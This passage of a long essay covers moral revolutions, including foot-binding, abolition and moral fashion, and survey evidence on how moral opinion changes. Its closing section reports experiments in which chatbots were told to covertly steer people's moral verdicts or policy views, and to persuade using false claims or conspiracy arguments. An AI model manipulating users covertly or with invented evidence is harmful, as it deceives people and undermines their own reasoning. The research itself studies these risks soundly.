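A moral revolution is a deep and widespread change in a society's moral norms. Lowe (2019), in *The Study of Moral Revolutions as Naturalized Moral Epistemology*, defines it as a substantial majority coming to accept a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. According to *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a 2022 survey by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, several other writers also require a change in behaviour. They disagree about whether a revolution has to be fast and whether anyone has to intend it.

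According to the survey, the philosopher Robert Baker distinguishes moral revolution from reform and drift. Reformers change a society's morals within a framework people already share. Revolutionaries deliberately replace the framework, so that people come to deplore what they once accepted, or the reverse. Drift transforms a society's morals without anyone campaigning for the change. A revolution need not be an improvement, and Baker counts Nazi medical ethics as a revolution.

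Baker's distinction depends on what the campaigners intend, so it doesn't settle how everyone else's values change. A dissident may think about slavery for twenty years, while her neighbour turns against it because the other men at his club have. A society can therefore go through a moral revolution while most of its members undergo something close to drift. The writers in the survey agree that rational arguments alone never bring about a moral revolution.

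### How foot-binding ended

Chinese families bound girls' feet for about a thousand years. They started when a girl was six to eight, bending her four smaller toes under the foot, forcing the sole towards the heel, and keeping the foot tightly wrapped day and night. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died from it.

People had objected to the custom long before it ended. The Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish it in 1665 and again in 1847. Influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, with no apparent effect. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought it useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly.

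In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai in 1895, and a Chinese society with headquarters there from 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The new Nationalist government banned binding in 1912. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (These figures presumably follow girls as they reached the age for binding, since older women could not get their feet back.)

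Mackie explains this speed with a model from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which the value of each choice to a family depends on how many other families make it. The scores below are invented to illustrate the idea:

| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −5 | −10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
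| 40 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 30 |

A family that stops footbinding alone scores −20, compared with 0 when every family binds. If 20 others stop too and their children can marry each other, they each score 0 again. A family could still do better by secretly going back to binding, but breaking a public pledge would disgrace it. Without pledges, natural feet would spread only after more than 40 other families had chosen them.

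The societies also taught people about the harm of binding and pointed out that no other country did it. In the table, this lowers the score for binding and raises the score for natural feet. The 20 pledged families are then enough to give everyone else a reason to follow, because natural feet now score 10 and binding scores 5.

*Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) disputes the common belief that footbinding helped women marry into higher-ranking families. In a sample of 7,314 rural women, two-thirds did not marry up and 22% married down. This is a bigger problem for Mackie's account of how the custom spread than for his account of how it ended, which requires only that parents feared an unbound daughter would marry badly. They could have been wrong about this for centuries, since testing it meant risking a daughter's future.

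### What honour added

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives honour the central role in his book *The Honor Code* (2010). In an interview with Big Think, he defines honour as an entitlement to respect under some code, and says that it moves people because they care how they look to others. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* reports Appiah's account that many parents already knew foot-binding was cruel but did it anyway because small feet stood for beauty, chastity and wealth.

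National humiliation helped to change the honour code that supported footbinding in China. A review of *The Honor Code* describes how foreigners sent photographs of the tiny bound feet around the world while China was suffering defeats by Japan, Britain and other powers. The reformers recruited high-ranking families, so upper-class boys grew up ready to marry girls with natural feet, and families had an honourable alternative to footbinding.

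If Appiah is right, conformity sustained foot-binding as well as helping to end it. A mother who hated binding her daughter's feet but did it anyway was a little like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Once the honor code changed, she could act on a value she had held all along, so it would be odd to say that conformity gave it to her.

A mother who had always thought small feet beautiful is a different case. National shame gave her a reason to stop binding her daughter's feet, but that reason concerned China's reputation, not her daughter's pain. If foreigners had admired bound feet, the same concern would have given her a reason to continue. In this respect, honour resembles Maya's app.

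### Abolition as a shared inquiry

Few people in Britain openly opposed slavery before the 1770s. In 1772 a judge, Lord Mansfield, ruled against a slave owner who wanted to ship a fugitive back to the colonies, and the public took him to mean that slavery was foreign to English law. Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others formed a society against the slave trade in 1787. They published testimony about the slave ships and collected petitions, and their supporters boycotted sugar. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807 and, according to the Sentience Institute's history of the movement, slavery itself in 1833. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown traces the movement's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which suggests that the quality of the arguments does not explain why it began when it did.

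The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson nevertheless regards abolition as a kind of inquiry. In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says moral principles are ones that everyone could agree to live by. Nobody can work out by thought alone what other people can accept, so societies have to try different rules and see how people fare under them. Anderson calls these trials experiments in living.

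Powerful people tend to misread the results. The French thinker Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately but wanted to free slaves only gradually, over decades. He believed slavery violated the slaves' rights, but he imagined they would riot if freed at once. Anderson thinks this shows bias, and that the remedy is what she calls contention, in which people who suffer under a rule protest, refuse to cooperate and make it hard for others to carry on as usual.

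Contention also supplies evidence. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that slaves were better off than northern workers. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and no stream of northern workers went south to ask for enslavement. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that the inquiry continued after abolition, as freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms of their work and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for.

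Others also find reasoning in moral revolutions. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls progressive social movements sources of moral inquiry. Klenk and colleagues report that Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell emphasise emotion and *consistency reasoning*, in which people notice that they judge similar cases differently. For example, someone who would be outraged if pirates sold her brother into slavery might begin to question whether it is right for her sugar merchant to buy people.

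Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit the British movement. Most of its members were white Britons, and few slaves or former slaves took part. Tam also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong, but that a shared idea of British honour, which included property and trade, kept them from acting on this. The abolitionists won by persuading Britons that the freedom they famously loved was freedom from arbitrary power, which no slave owner could respect.

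The first point is fair, but Tam's own evidence casts doubt on the second. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that while the slave trade was growing, no opponent of arbitrary power had questioned the justice of slavery. If so, many Britons had not seen that their opposition to arbitrary power applied to slavery. Persuading them that it did looks like consistency reasoning on a national scale, even if campaigners made the argument attractive by appealing to pride.

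Anderson's account fits the case of animals less well. The philosopher Allen Buchanan calls the recognition that animals have moral standing a true moral revolution. But animals cannot organise a boycott, so human reflection must have played a larger part in this change.

### Moral fashion

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most recent moral change is fashion. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, he explains that people gain status by starting a trend or joining it early, and drop it once enough low-status people have taken it up. A new fashion only has to avoid being clearly worse than the old one, so fashions flourish where people disagree about how to judge quality. Screws mostly don't have fashions, because engineers largely agree on what makes a good screw. Morality is more like socks, which do have fashions, but discomfort limits how strange socks can become, and Hanson sees no obvious limit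 for morals.

Hanson thinks that a few centuries ago, when hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures faced famine, plague and war, those with harmful norms tended to die out. Now there are far fewer cultures, they are rich and fairly safe, and activists gain status by changing their norms, so norms change faster than selection can remove harmful ones. Hanson calls this *cultural drift* and considers low birth rates one of its effects. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* adds that modern wealth makes ordinary people feel like the elites of the past, who set moral rules for everyone else. Hanson would like people to discourage cultural activism and tolerate deeper differences between cultures.

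Hanson may well be right about why many people take up a cause. A man who joined the sugar boycott because the best families had joined was following a fashion, even though the cause was good. But Hanson judges norms by whether they are adaptive, meaning that they help a culture survive and spread, and this is a doubtful standard for growth. Foot-binding lasted a thousand years, so either adaptive norms can be terrible or selection can leave a bad custom in place for centuries, as Mackie's model would predict.

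*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about one of his talks, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies by having more children, selection is working normally. Hanson replied that we would lose things we value about our culture. That is a reasonable fear, but it no longer depends on an outside view of which cultures are fit. It is the ordinary fear that our descendants won't share our values, and anyone who hopes that values will improve has to accept some difference between their values and ours.

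### Whether convergence points to moral truth

One of Hanson's readers objected that moral change, unlike a random walk, seems to go in a particular direction. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues from a similar observation in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He claims that values have become more liberal throughout history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this. If he is right, a person who follows the trend is moving towards the truth, whatever her reasons.

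Debunkers reply that the trend came from causes that would have operated whether or not liberalism was correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, proposes that many people favour liberal values out of self-interest, and that prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to empathise with others. Cofnas argues that evolution gave us empathy for reasons unconnected with moral truth, so beliefs based on it are not evidence of moral facts. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues that the historical record fits anti-realism better than realism. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, denies that there is a convergence to explain, because he thinks people in different cultures and periods have agreed about basic values all along. He still believes in moral progress, which he thinks comes mainly through institutions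 and doesn't require moral facts.

Cofnas's reply weakens Huemer's argument much more than Anderson's, because a cause of moral change may track what people can accept even if it doesn't track independent moral facts. If morality consists of rules that everyone could accept, then the self-interest of people who refuse to be slaves is the right kind of evidence. Empathy can also be part of reflection, as it was when Maya met the hungry man.

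### When a crowd is evidence

Perhaps many moral changes begin with reflection and spread through conformity. If so, those who conform may be acting sensibly, because other people's opinions can be evidence.

Condorcet worked out the mathematics of majority judgment in 1785. Suppose that each person who thinks about a question alone has a 60% chance of getting it right. If 101 people judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if 100 of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 independent judges will be right only about 2% of the time. An anti-realist can use the same figures by taking the right answer to be the one a person would accept after looking into the matter.

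A unanimous meeting of planters is poor evidence that slavery is acceptable. Agreement among Quakers, former slaves and former slave-ship captains that slavery was wrong is much better evidence, because they came to the question from such different positions. Later converts, however many, may add very little evidence if they were only copying each other.

What happens to early converts can also provide evidence. When the first girls with natural feet married well, their neighbours learned that this was possible. A family that then stopped binding was copying others, but it was also responding to evidence that would have been too risky to gather itself.

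### Whether a society can pass a test for persons

The tests of autonomy were designed for individuals. Christman's question of whether the person would have resisted had no single answer for the British Empire of 1780, because the planters would have resisted abolition and their slaves would have welcomed it. If only people with political power count, abolition fails the test because the slaves had none, which is also why they needed abolition.

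Approving of a change afterwards is no better a test for a society than it was for Maya. Klenk and colleagues write that after a moral revolution people find the old view puzzling or even unthinkable, but people would probably feel the same after a revolution for the worse.

Weimer's requirement, that a person be able to respond when something important changes, carries over better. A society meets it to the extent that critics can speak, people harmed by a norm can protest, and a few families can depart from the norm without being ruined. Nineteenth-century China did badly on the last of these. Many parents could see that foot-binding was cruel, but no family could safely stop alone, and it took the pledge societies to make stopping possible.

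So a society may be unable to reconsider a norm that many of its members reject. It may also reconsider a norm well even if most of its members hardly think about it, just as patients benefit from medical research they never read.

Most people alive today learned as children that slavery is wrong and never had to work it out for themselves. The belief can still be their own, since they could read what former slaves wrote and see why it matters. But someone who condemns slavery only because everyone else does might stop if everyone else stopped. She may also fail to object when she hears that an employer has taken his workers' passports, because nobody around her has called it slavery yet.

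## What surveys and experiments show about why moral opinion changes

Researchers can't ask the Britons of 1807 why they turned against the slave trade, but they have better records of modern opinion. The General Social Survey has polled samples of American adults about race, sex, abortion and many other subjects since 1972, and some studies have interviewed the same people several times. These records let researchers check whether moral opinion changes because people meet good reasons, because they conform, or because older people die and are replaced by younger people with different views.

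| Main cause | Positions that should gain | What adults should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Those with stronger arguments | Change after meeting the arguments, and stay changed |
| Conformity | Those that seem to be growing popular | Change after noticing that other people have |
| Generations | Those that people absorb when young | Mostly keep the views they have |

These explanations can overlap. Young people may hold a new view because its arguments are better or because their friends hold it, so finding that generations matter shows when people acquire their values but not how.

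### Whether better arguments win

Pontus Strimling and his colleagues think that a moral position gains support if arguments about harm and fairness favour it. They measure how far the arguments favour one side by asking people which kinds of argument could support each side of an issue, including the side they reject. Suppose 70% say that concern about harm could support legalising something and 40% say it could support banning it, and for fairness the figures are 80% and 20%. The advantage of legalising is the average of the two gaps, (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. An issue with equally good arguments on both sides scores zero.

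Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that, across 74 issues, positions with a stronger link to harm and fairness were more likely to gain support and gained it faster. The case for same-sex marriage draws on fairness, while the case against it draws on authority and purity. Opinion about euthanasia, which has powerful arguments on both sides, has moved more slowly.

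Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies and added arguments about liberty. They registered their plan in advance. The arguments again predicted which way norms moved, and the effect was stronger in societies that rely more on such arguments.

The proposed explanation is that almost everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, whereas arguments about authority, loyalty and purity influence mainly conservatives. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports supporting evidence from an experiment that gave 375 people arguments on nine issues. The explanation would also explain why American liberals and conservatives change their opinions in the same direction on many moral issues, with conservatives changing later, a pattern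 described in *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024).

These results are hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that moral change is mostly fashion, since changes in fashion can't be predicted from the arguments for them. But the results compare issues rather than individual people, so a few people might find an argument convincing and everyone else might copy them. The measure also counts how many people think fairness supports a position, not whether it does.

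Evidence about political discussion is just as ambiguous. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) used two American surveys, of 4,395 and 17,653 people, and found that liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal opinions, but found little connection among conservatives. The more talkative liberals may have heard more good arguments or talked mostly to other liberals.

### How seldom adults change for good

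Someone who gives a new answer to an old question may have changed her mind, but she may also have misread the question or been in an odd mood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found a way to separate lasting changes from the rest. They used 183 items from the General Social Survey that the same people had answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they only waver around a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. In symbols,

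expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer].

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means views are settled, and a φ near 1 means changes last. Most items had a φ between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been wavering, about half of them, or 129, should have kept the new answer at the third interview. Instead 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds lastingly. Most of the 183 questions showed a similarly low rate of lasting change, none went above 5%, and 75 showed no sign of it.

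Downey calculates in *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* that Americans' average conservatism in the survey nevertheless fell by 16.4 percentage points between 1972 and 2024. About 11.8 points of that drop came from new generations replacing old ones and 4.6 from people changing their minds.

Moral opinions may be especially hard to shift. Luttrell and Togans (2021) summarise experiments in which people who saw an issue as moral yielded less to both group pressure and persuasive arguments. These findings count against the view that either reasons or conformity quickly changes adults' values.

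Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that φ misses any change in which everybody moves the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs it. Four years is also a short time in which to detect slow change. If only 1% of people changed every two years, a fifth of the population could change over forty years, provided that different people changed each time. The lawyer who drifted away from legal aid might have given nearly the same answers in any two consecutive interviews.

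Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, therefore used six much longer panel studies. The study found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. So adults rarely change their values within a few years, but their values are not fixed by thirty.

When moral opinion changes because younger generations replace older ones, there are fewer individual changes of mind for tests of autonomy to assess. A man who dies at eighty with the opinions he had at twenty has neither reflected his way to new values nor drifted into them, though his society's values have changed. Whether that change involved reflection depends on how his grandchildren formed their views.

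### Same-sex marriage, where people did change their minds

Support for same-sex marriage rose too fast for younger generations replacing older ones to be the main explanation. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, reports that 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry in 1988, and 59.2% in 2016. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, support has risen since 2004 from 20% to 49% among people born between 1928 and 1945, and from 45% to 78% among people born after 1980. Even if every American had held the youngest group's 2004 views, support would have been only 45%.

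*Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), which used answers from 13,483 adults, likewise attributes the rise mainly to a change across all ages. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change. Support for legalising marijuana also grew a lot in those years, but that growth came mostly from new generations.

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, interviewed the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Between interviews, 16% to 29% changed their view, mostly towards support. They compared each person with their earlier self, so fixed traits such as a tolerant upbringing could not produce the results. People became more supportive as they got to know gay people, became less religious or gained more education.

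The order of events is less certain, because a gay man may wait to tell a friend until the friend seems more accepting. Lee and Mutz checked for this kind of problem and found little sign of it. Religion is harder to interpret because it can be either a cause or a result of moral opinion. *Moral Power*, which draws on four panel studies from 1992 to 2012, found that religion and party shaped people's opinions on issues such as abortion and gay rights, and that these opinions also led some people to change their religion or party. A woman who stops going to church because she supports her gay brother is doing the opposite of conforming, since she gives up a group to keep an opinion.

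Conversation seems to affect whether people change their moral opinions. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* compares two models of data from the World Values Survey. In one, each generation's opinions stay fixed, and in the other they can change over time. When the second model fits the data much better, people have probably been changing their minds. The paper reports that people do this less on topics they find hard to talk about.

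Deep canvassing gives more direct evidence. Canvassers visit voters, listen without judging, and exchange personal stories. In a 2016 trial in Miami, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In their later trials on attitudes to immigrants, arguments alone had no detectable effect, while conversations that also included stories had a small, lasting effect. This counts against a narrow view of reasoning as argument alone, but a story about being judged for one's accent can also give a listener a reason to change their mind.

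### When the norm moves and private opinion does not

In June 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the ruling. People came to see other Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes did not measurably change. The perceived norm moved first, as the conformity explanation predicts, and personal attitudes might have followed after the study ended.

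Other studies of legalisation have mixed results. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, cite research finding that residents of states that legalised same-sex marriage were much more likely to become accepting than hostile. They also cite a study finding that anti-gay feeling rose after the national ruling among some residents of states that had not passed such a law themselves.

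A change in public norms can hide the fact that values haven't changed, because people hear what others say, not what they think. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 employees disapprove of same-sex marriage and say so at lunch. After the ruling, 40 of them start saying they approve because they worry about promotion. Stated approval doubles from 40 to 80, and a new employee will conclude that nearly everyone approves. Nobody's values have changed, and the 40 who switched could start voicing disapproval again as soon as the management changed.

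The pretence may still affect what people believe. The new employee hears few objections and may sincerely adopt the view that her colleagues only profess. The 40 no longer say what they think, so nobody argues with them and they have fewer occasions to reconsider. Public pressure could therefore change the next generation's views while making the present generation less likely to reflect on its own.

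Surveys can run into the same problem. Rosenfeld points out that from 2006 to 2018 the General Social Survey's statement about marriage rights left out the word "should". After the ruling, an opponent could agree that same-sex couples have the right to marry because it was now the law. Lee and Mutz's evidence is safer in this respect because they asked what people supported, and people answered on a screen instead of to an interviewer in person.

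Downey finds in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points between 1990 and 2020 and has risen a little since. The recent rise could mean that some people have changed their minds again, or that some who were opposed all along now feel free to say so.

### Whether reasoning causes moral progress

In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May argue that reasoning can improve moral opinion in several ways. People can apply a principle, notice that they treat similar cases differently, or rely on *social proof*, which means taking other people's behaviour as evidence about what to do.

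Kumar and May's best evidence that principles change moral opinion comes from a university ethics class. Some students studied an argument for vegetarianism and others an argument for giving to charity, and the researchers tracked what they bought with meal vouchers. Those who studied the vegetarianism argument bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks. As evidence that people also change their opinions to be consistent, Kumar and May cite experiments about runaway trolleys. People who have just judged it wrong to push a man to his death to save five others are more likely to say that it is wrong to save the five by diverting the trolley towards one person. As evidence for social proof, they cite a study in a campus café. Customers who read that 30% of Americans were *starting* to eat less meat ordered slightly more meatless meals than customers who read that 30% made an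 effort to eat less meat.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, conclude from a review of such evidence that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They argue mainly against a book by Kumar and Richmond Campbell. They ask whether reasoning causes progress directly, by changing enough individual minds to change society. They set aside the possibility that it persuades a few people whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity.

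Rehren and Blunden first doubt that the laboratory evidence shows much. In one of the main trolley studies, the order of the cases moved people's ratings by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and this shift can be explained without consistency reasoning. Coming to think that slavery is wrong is a far larger change, on a very different subject. Small effects could add up, but only if people reason about morality often and the effects last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that have measured either.

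The historical evidence also leaves open whether and how learning changed people's opinions. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 30 learn more about gay people's lives and 30 become more accepting. These could be the same 30 people or two separate groups, and learning could explain the acceptance only in the first case. Even if they are the same people, they may have become more accepting before they learned more, or pressure from friends may have led to both. And if learning did cause the acceptance, it may have done so by increasing sympathy. Rehren and Blunden cite research suggesting that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, with knowledge playing a smaller part.

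Kumar and May agree that argument alone is not enough, and they think reasoning is often unconscious, social and slow. Appiah points out that the arguments against practices like foot-binding were familiar long before the practices ended. Kumar and May answer that moral arguments are like avocado trees, which take years to bear fruit. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because a defender can always say that an argument that has changed nobody's mind needs more time.

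Part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. A man who comes to support same-sex marriage because his three most sensible friends do is using social proof, which Kumar and May count as reasoning if he takes their opinion as evidence. Rehren and Blunden would want to know whether he was just conforming, and Kumar and May admit that existing studies often cannot settle this. Rehren and Blunden seem to be right on the larger question, since the voucher evidence shows that an argument can change what people do for some weeks, but not that arguments changed opinion across a country.

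The researchers' conclusion is less discouraging than it sounds for people who want to grow. Researchers have to separate inference from sympathy to find out what causes moral change, but a person can decide whether a change was her own without separating them, because pity for a hungry man can be part of reflection.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Researchers would need to follow the same people for years and record the arguments they encounter, what they think others believe, and the opinions they give in confidence. Frequent interviews would show which of these changed first. Rehren and Blunden also want studies of how often people reason about morality in daily life, because laboratory experiments cannot show this.

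Experiments could then vary the arguments and the apparent norm separately. For example, researchers could truthfully tell people who had recently come to accept same-sex marriage that opposition has risen slightly since 2020, or ask them about a case that nobody around them has discussed yet. As with slavery, those who had changed their minds only because others did should be more likely to become less sure when told of the rise, and to have nothing to say about the new case.

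## How far AI can change values when it tries

Chatbots have made persuasion experiments much easier to run, because one instruction can produce thousands of conversations with the same aim. Researchers have told AI models to change people's minds about subjects from chemtrails to nuclear disarmament, and measured how much participants' views changed.

The studies measured different things. Suppose an AI talks to Maya about poverty. It might change a factual belief, such as whether a charity's programme works, or a policy opinion, such as whether the government should spend more on foreign aid. It might also change a moral verdict, such as how badly a man behaved when he walked past a beggar, or a value, such as how much she cares about strangers in general. Her beliefs, opinions and verdicts can change while her values stay the same. If Maya learns that officials steal most of the aid budget,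 she may turn against foreign aid because she cares about the poor.

Most of the experiments measured beliefs or policy opinions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured people's value priorities, but its chatbots had no instructions to persuade, and the shift it found in those priorities had faded by the next task. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a persuader can succeed by changing what people value as well as what they know. In its last experiment, OpenAI's model o3 was better than human persuaders at getting people to choose a particular proposal, but those choices don't show whether people's values or their beliefs had changed.

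### Moral verdicts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to testing values, though they measured verdicts on particular cases. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promotes his relative despite her poor work. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. For four of the cases, the chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

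The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat, and averaged 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of the 47 had also given low ratings in these rounds. Those ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat, and averaged 4.7 at the follow-up. Average ratings in the harmless rounds barely changed.

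So the chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they tend to go anyway. Suppose a woman usually rates the manager's conduct at about 6 but happens to say 8 today. She will probably give a lower number next time, whether or not anyone argues with her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The average for the harmless rounds would not show it, because high ratings that fell and low ratings that rose would cancel out.

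Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the harmless rounds into high and low first ratings. Immediately after the chats, neither group had moved much, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about had changed, so the immediate effect is probably real. Two weeks later, the high ratings from the harmless rounds had fallen too. The researchers infer that persuasion lasted, because the ratings it had lowered stayed low. That doesn't follow, since ratings that nobody had argued about were also falling. The researchers report no test of whether the two sets of high ratings still differed at two weeks.

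The harmless rounds also involved no discussion of the case. Five minutes of thinking about why a manager might favour his relative could soften a harsh verdict even if the chatbot wasn't trying to change it. The chatbot was told to raise considerations such as motives, pressure and whether the harm was reversible, mostly through questions. A good teacher might do the same, but this chatbot was also told to appear neutral, raise mainly the considerations on one side and never reveal which way it was pushing.

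Participants apparently did not notice, though the evidence is indirect. They found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The chats also had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. Punishment is a separate judgment, but someone who had come to care less about favouritism would probably want to punish it less. The chats therefore seem more likely to have changed how people saw the particular case than how much they cared about favouritism.

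### Hidden and open persuasion

Many people fear that a company could quietly tell its chatbot to steer millions of users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they had built for everyday use. They let people use it for four weeks, then divided 3,160 of them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The remaining users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

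Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If 100 people stood in a line from least to most supportive, the smaller shift would move someone in the middle past one other person, and the larger would move them past about 14.

The chatbot that was covertly trying to persuade users rarely had an opportunity to do so. Four in ten of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot discussed it in only a few sentences. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI, had predicted something like this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), arguing that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

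Secrecy itself was less of an obstacle. In an earlier trial on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with either a balanced version of the chatbot or one that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health. The hidden slant moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, so hidden persuasion can work if people are already discussing the subject.

The main result is reassuring about hidden campaigns on a single policy, but less so about values. A chatbot can promote basic income only when the subject comes up, whereas values are relevant to much of what people ask about. If the lawyer asks her assistant about her hours, a difficult client and a job offer, it has three chances to praise ambition. Nobody has tested how far this would change her values. The experiment covered one little-discussed issue, allowed at most one brief mention per conversation,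 and relied on instructions instead of training a model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

Users with the hidden persuader were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would presumably lose more customers. But a general slant towards ambition might be harder to notice than repeated remarks about basic income.

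### How much of the effect runs through evidence

The largest of these projects, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), studied conversations between 76,977 people and 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Of the eight strategies it compared, which included storytelling and moral appeals, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes election experiments in which chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers barred them from using facts and evidence.

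This seems encouraging for people who want their views to change in response to reasons. It also contrasts with the canvassing trials on immigration, in which arguments had no detectable effect without personal stories. But the claims that persuade people may be false, since the methods that made models more persuasive in the same 2025 experiments also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI models against professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models were more persuasive, apparently because they could produce many claims quickly. When the researchers forced a model to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims seemed to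 work about as well as true ones. People who were told more falsehoods were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

People also seem less resistant to persuasion by an AI than by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They thought an AI could not be persuaded, so they saw little point in trying.

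People test reasons partly by arguing back. Someone who stops arguing because her conversation partner won't change position has no better grounds for agreeing than she had before. This does little harm in a short conversation about exercise, but if she took every moral question to an AI, she would lose a good deal of practice at testing reasons.

### Whether true conclusions have an advantage

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine et al., 2026) measured how much AI could change 3,996 Americans' belief in conspiracy theories. Each person named a theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised and lowered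 belief by about as much. In both experiments, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it, and said they had learned more from them.

The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points, but now raised it by only 4.6:

| GPT-4o's instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
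|---|---|---|
| Free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Part of the difference arose because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Sometimes it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when the model did argue for the theory, its case was weaker.

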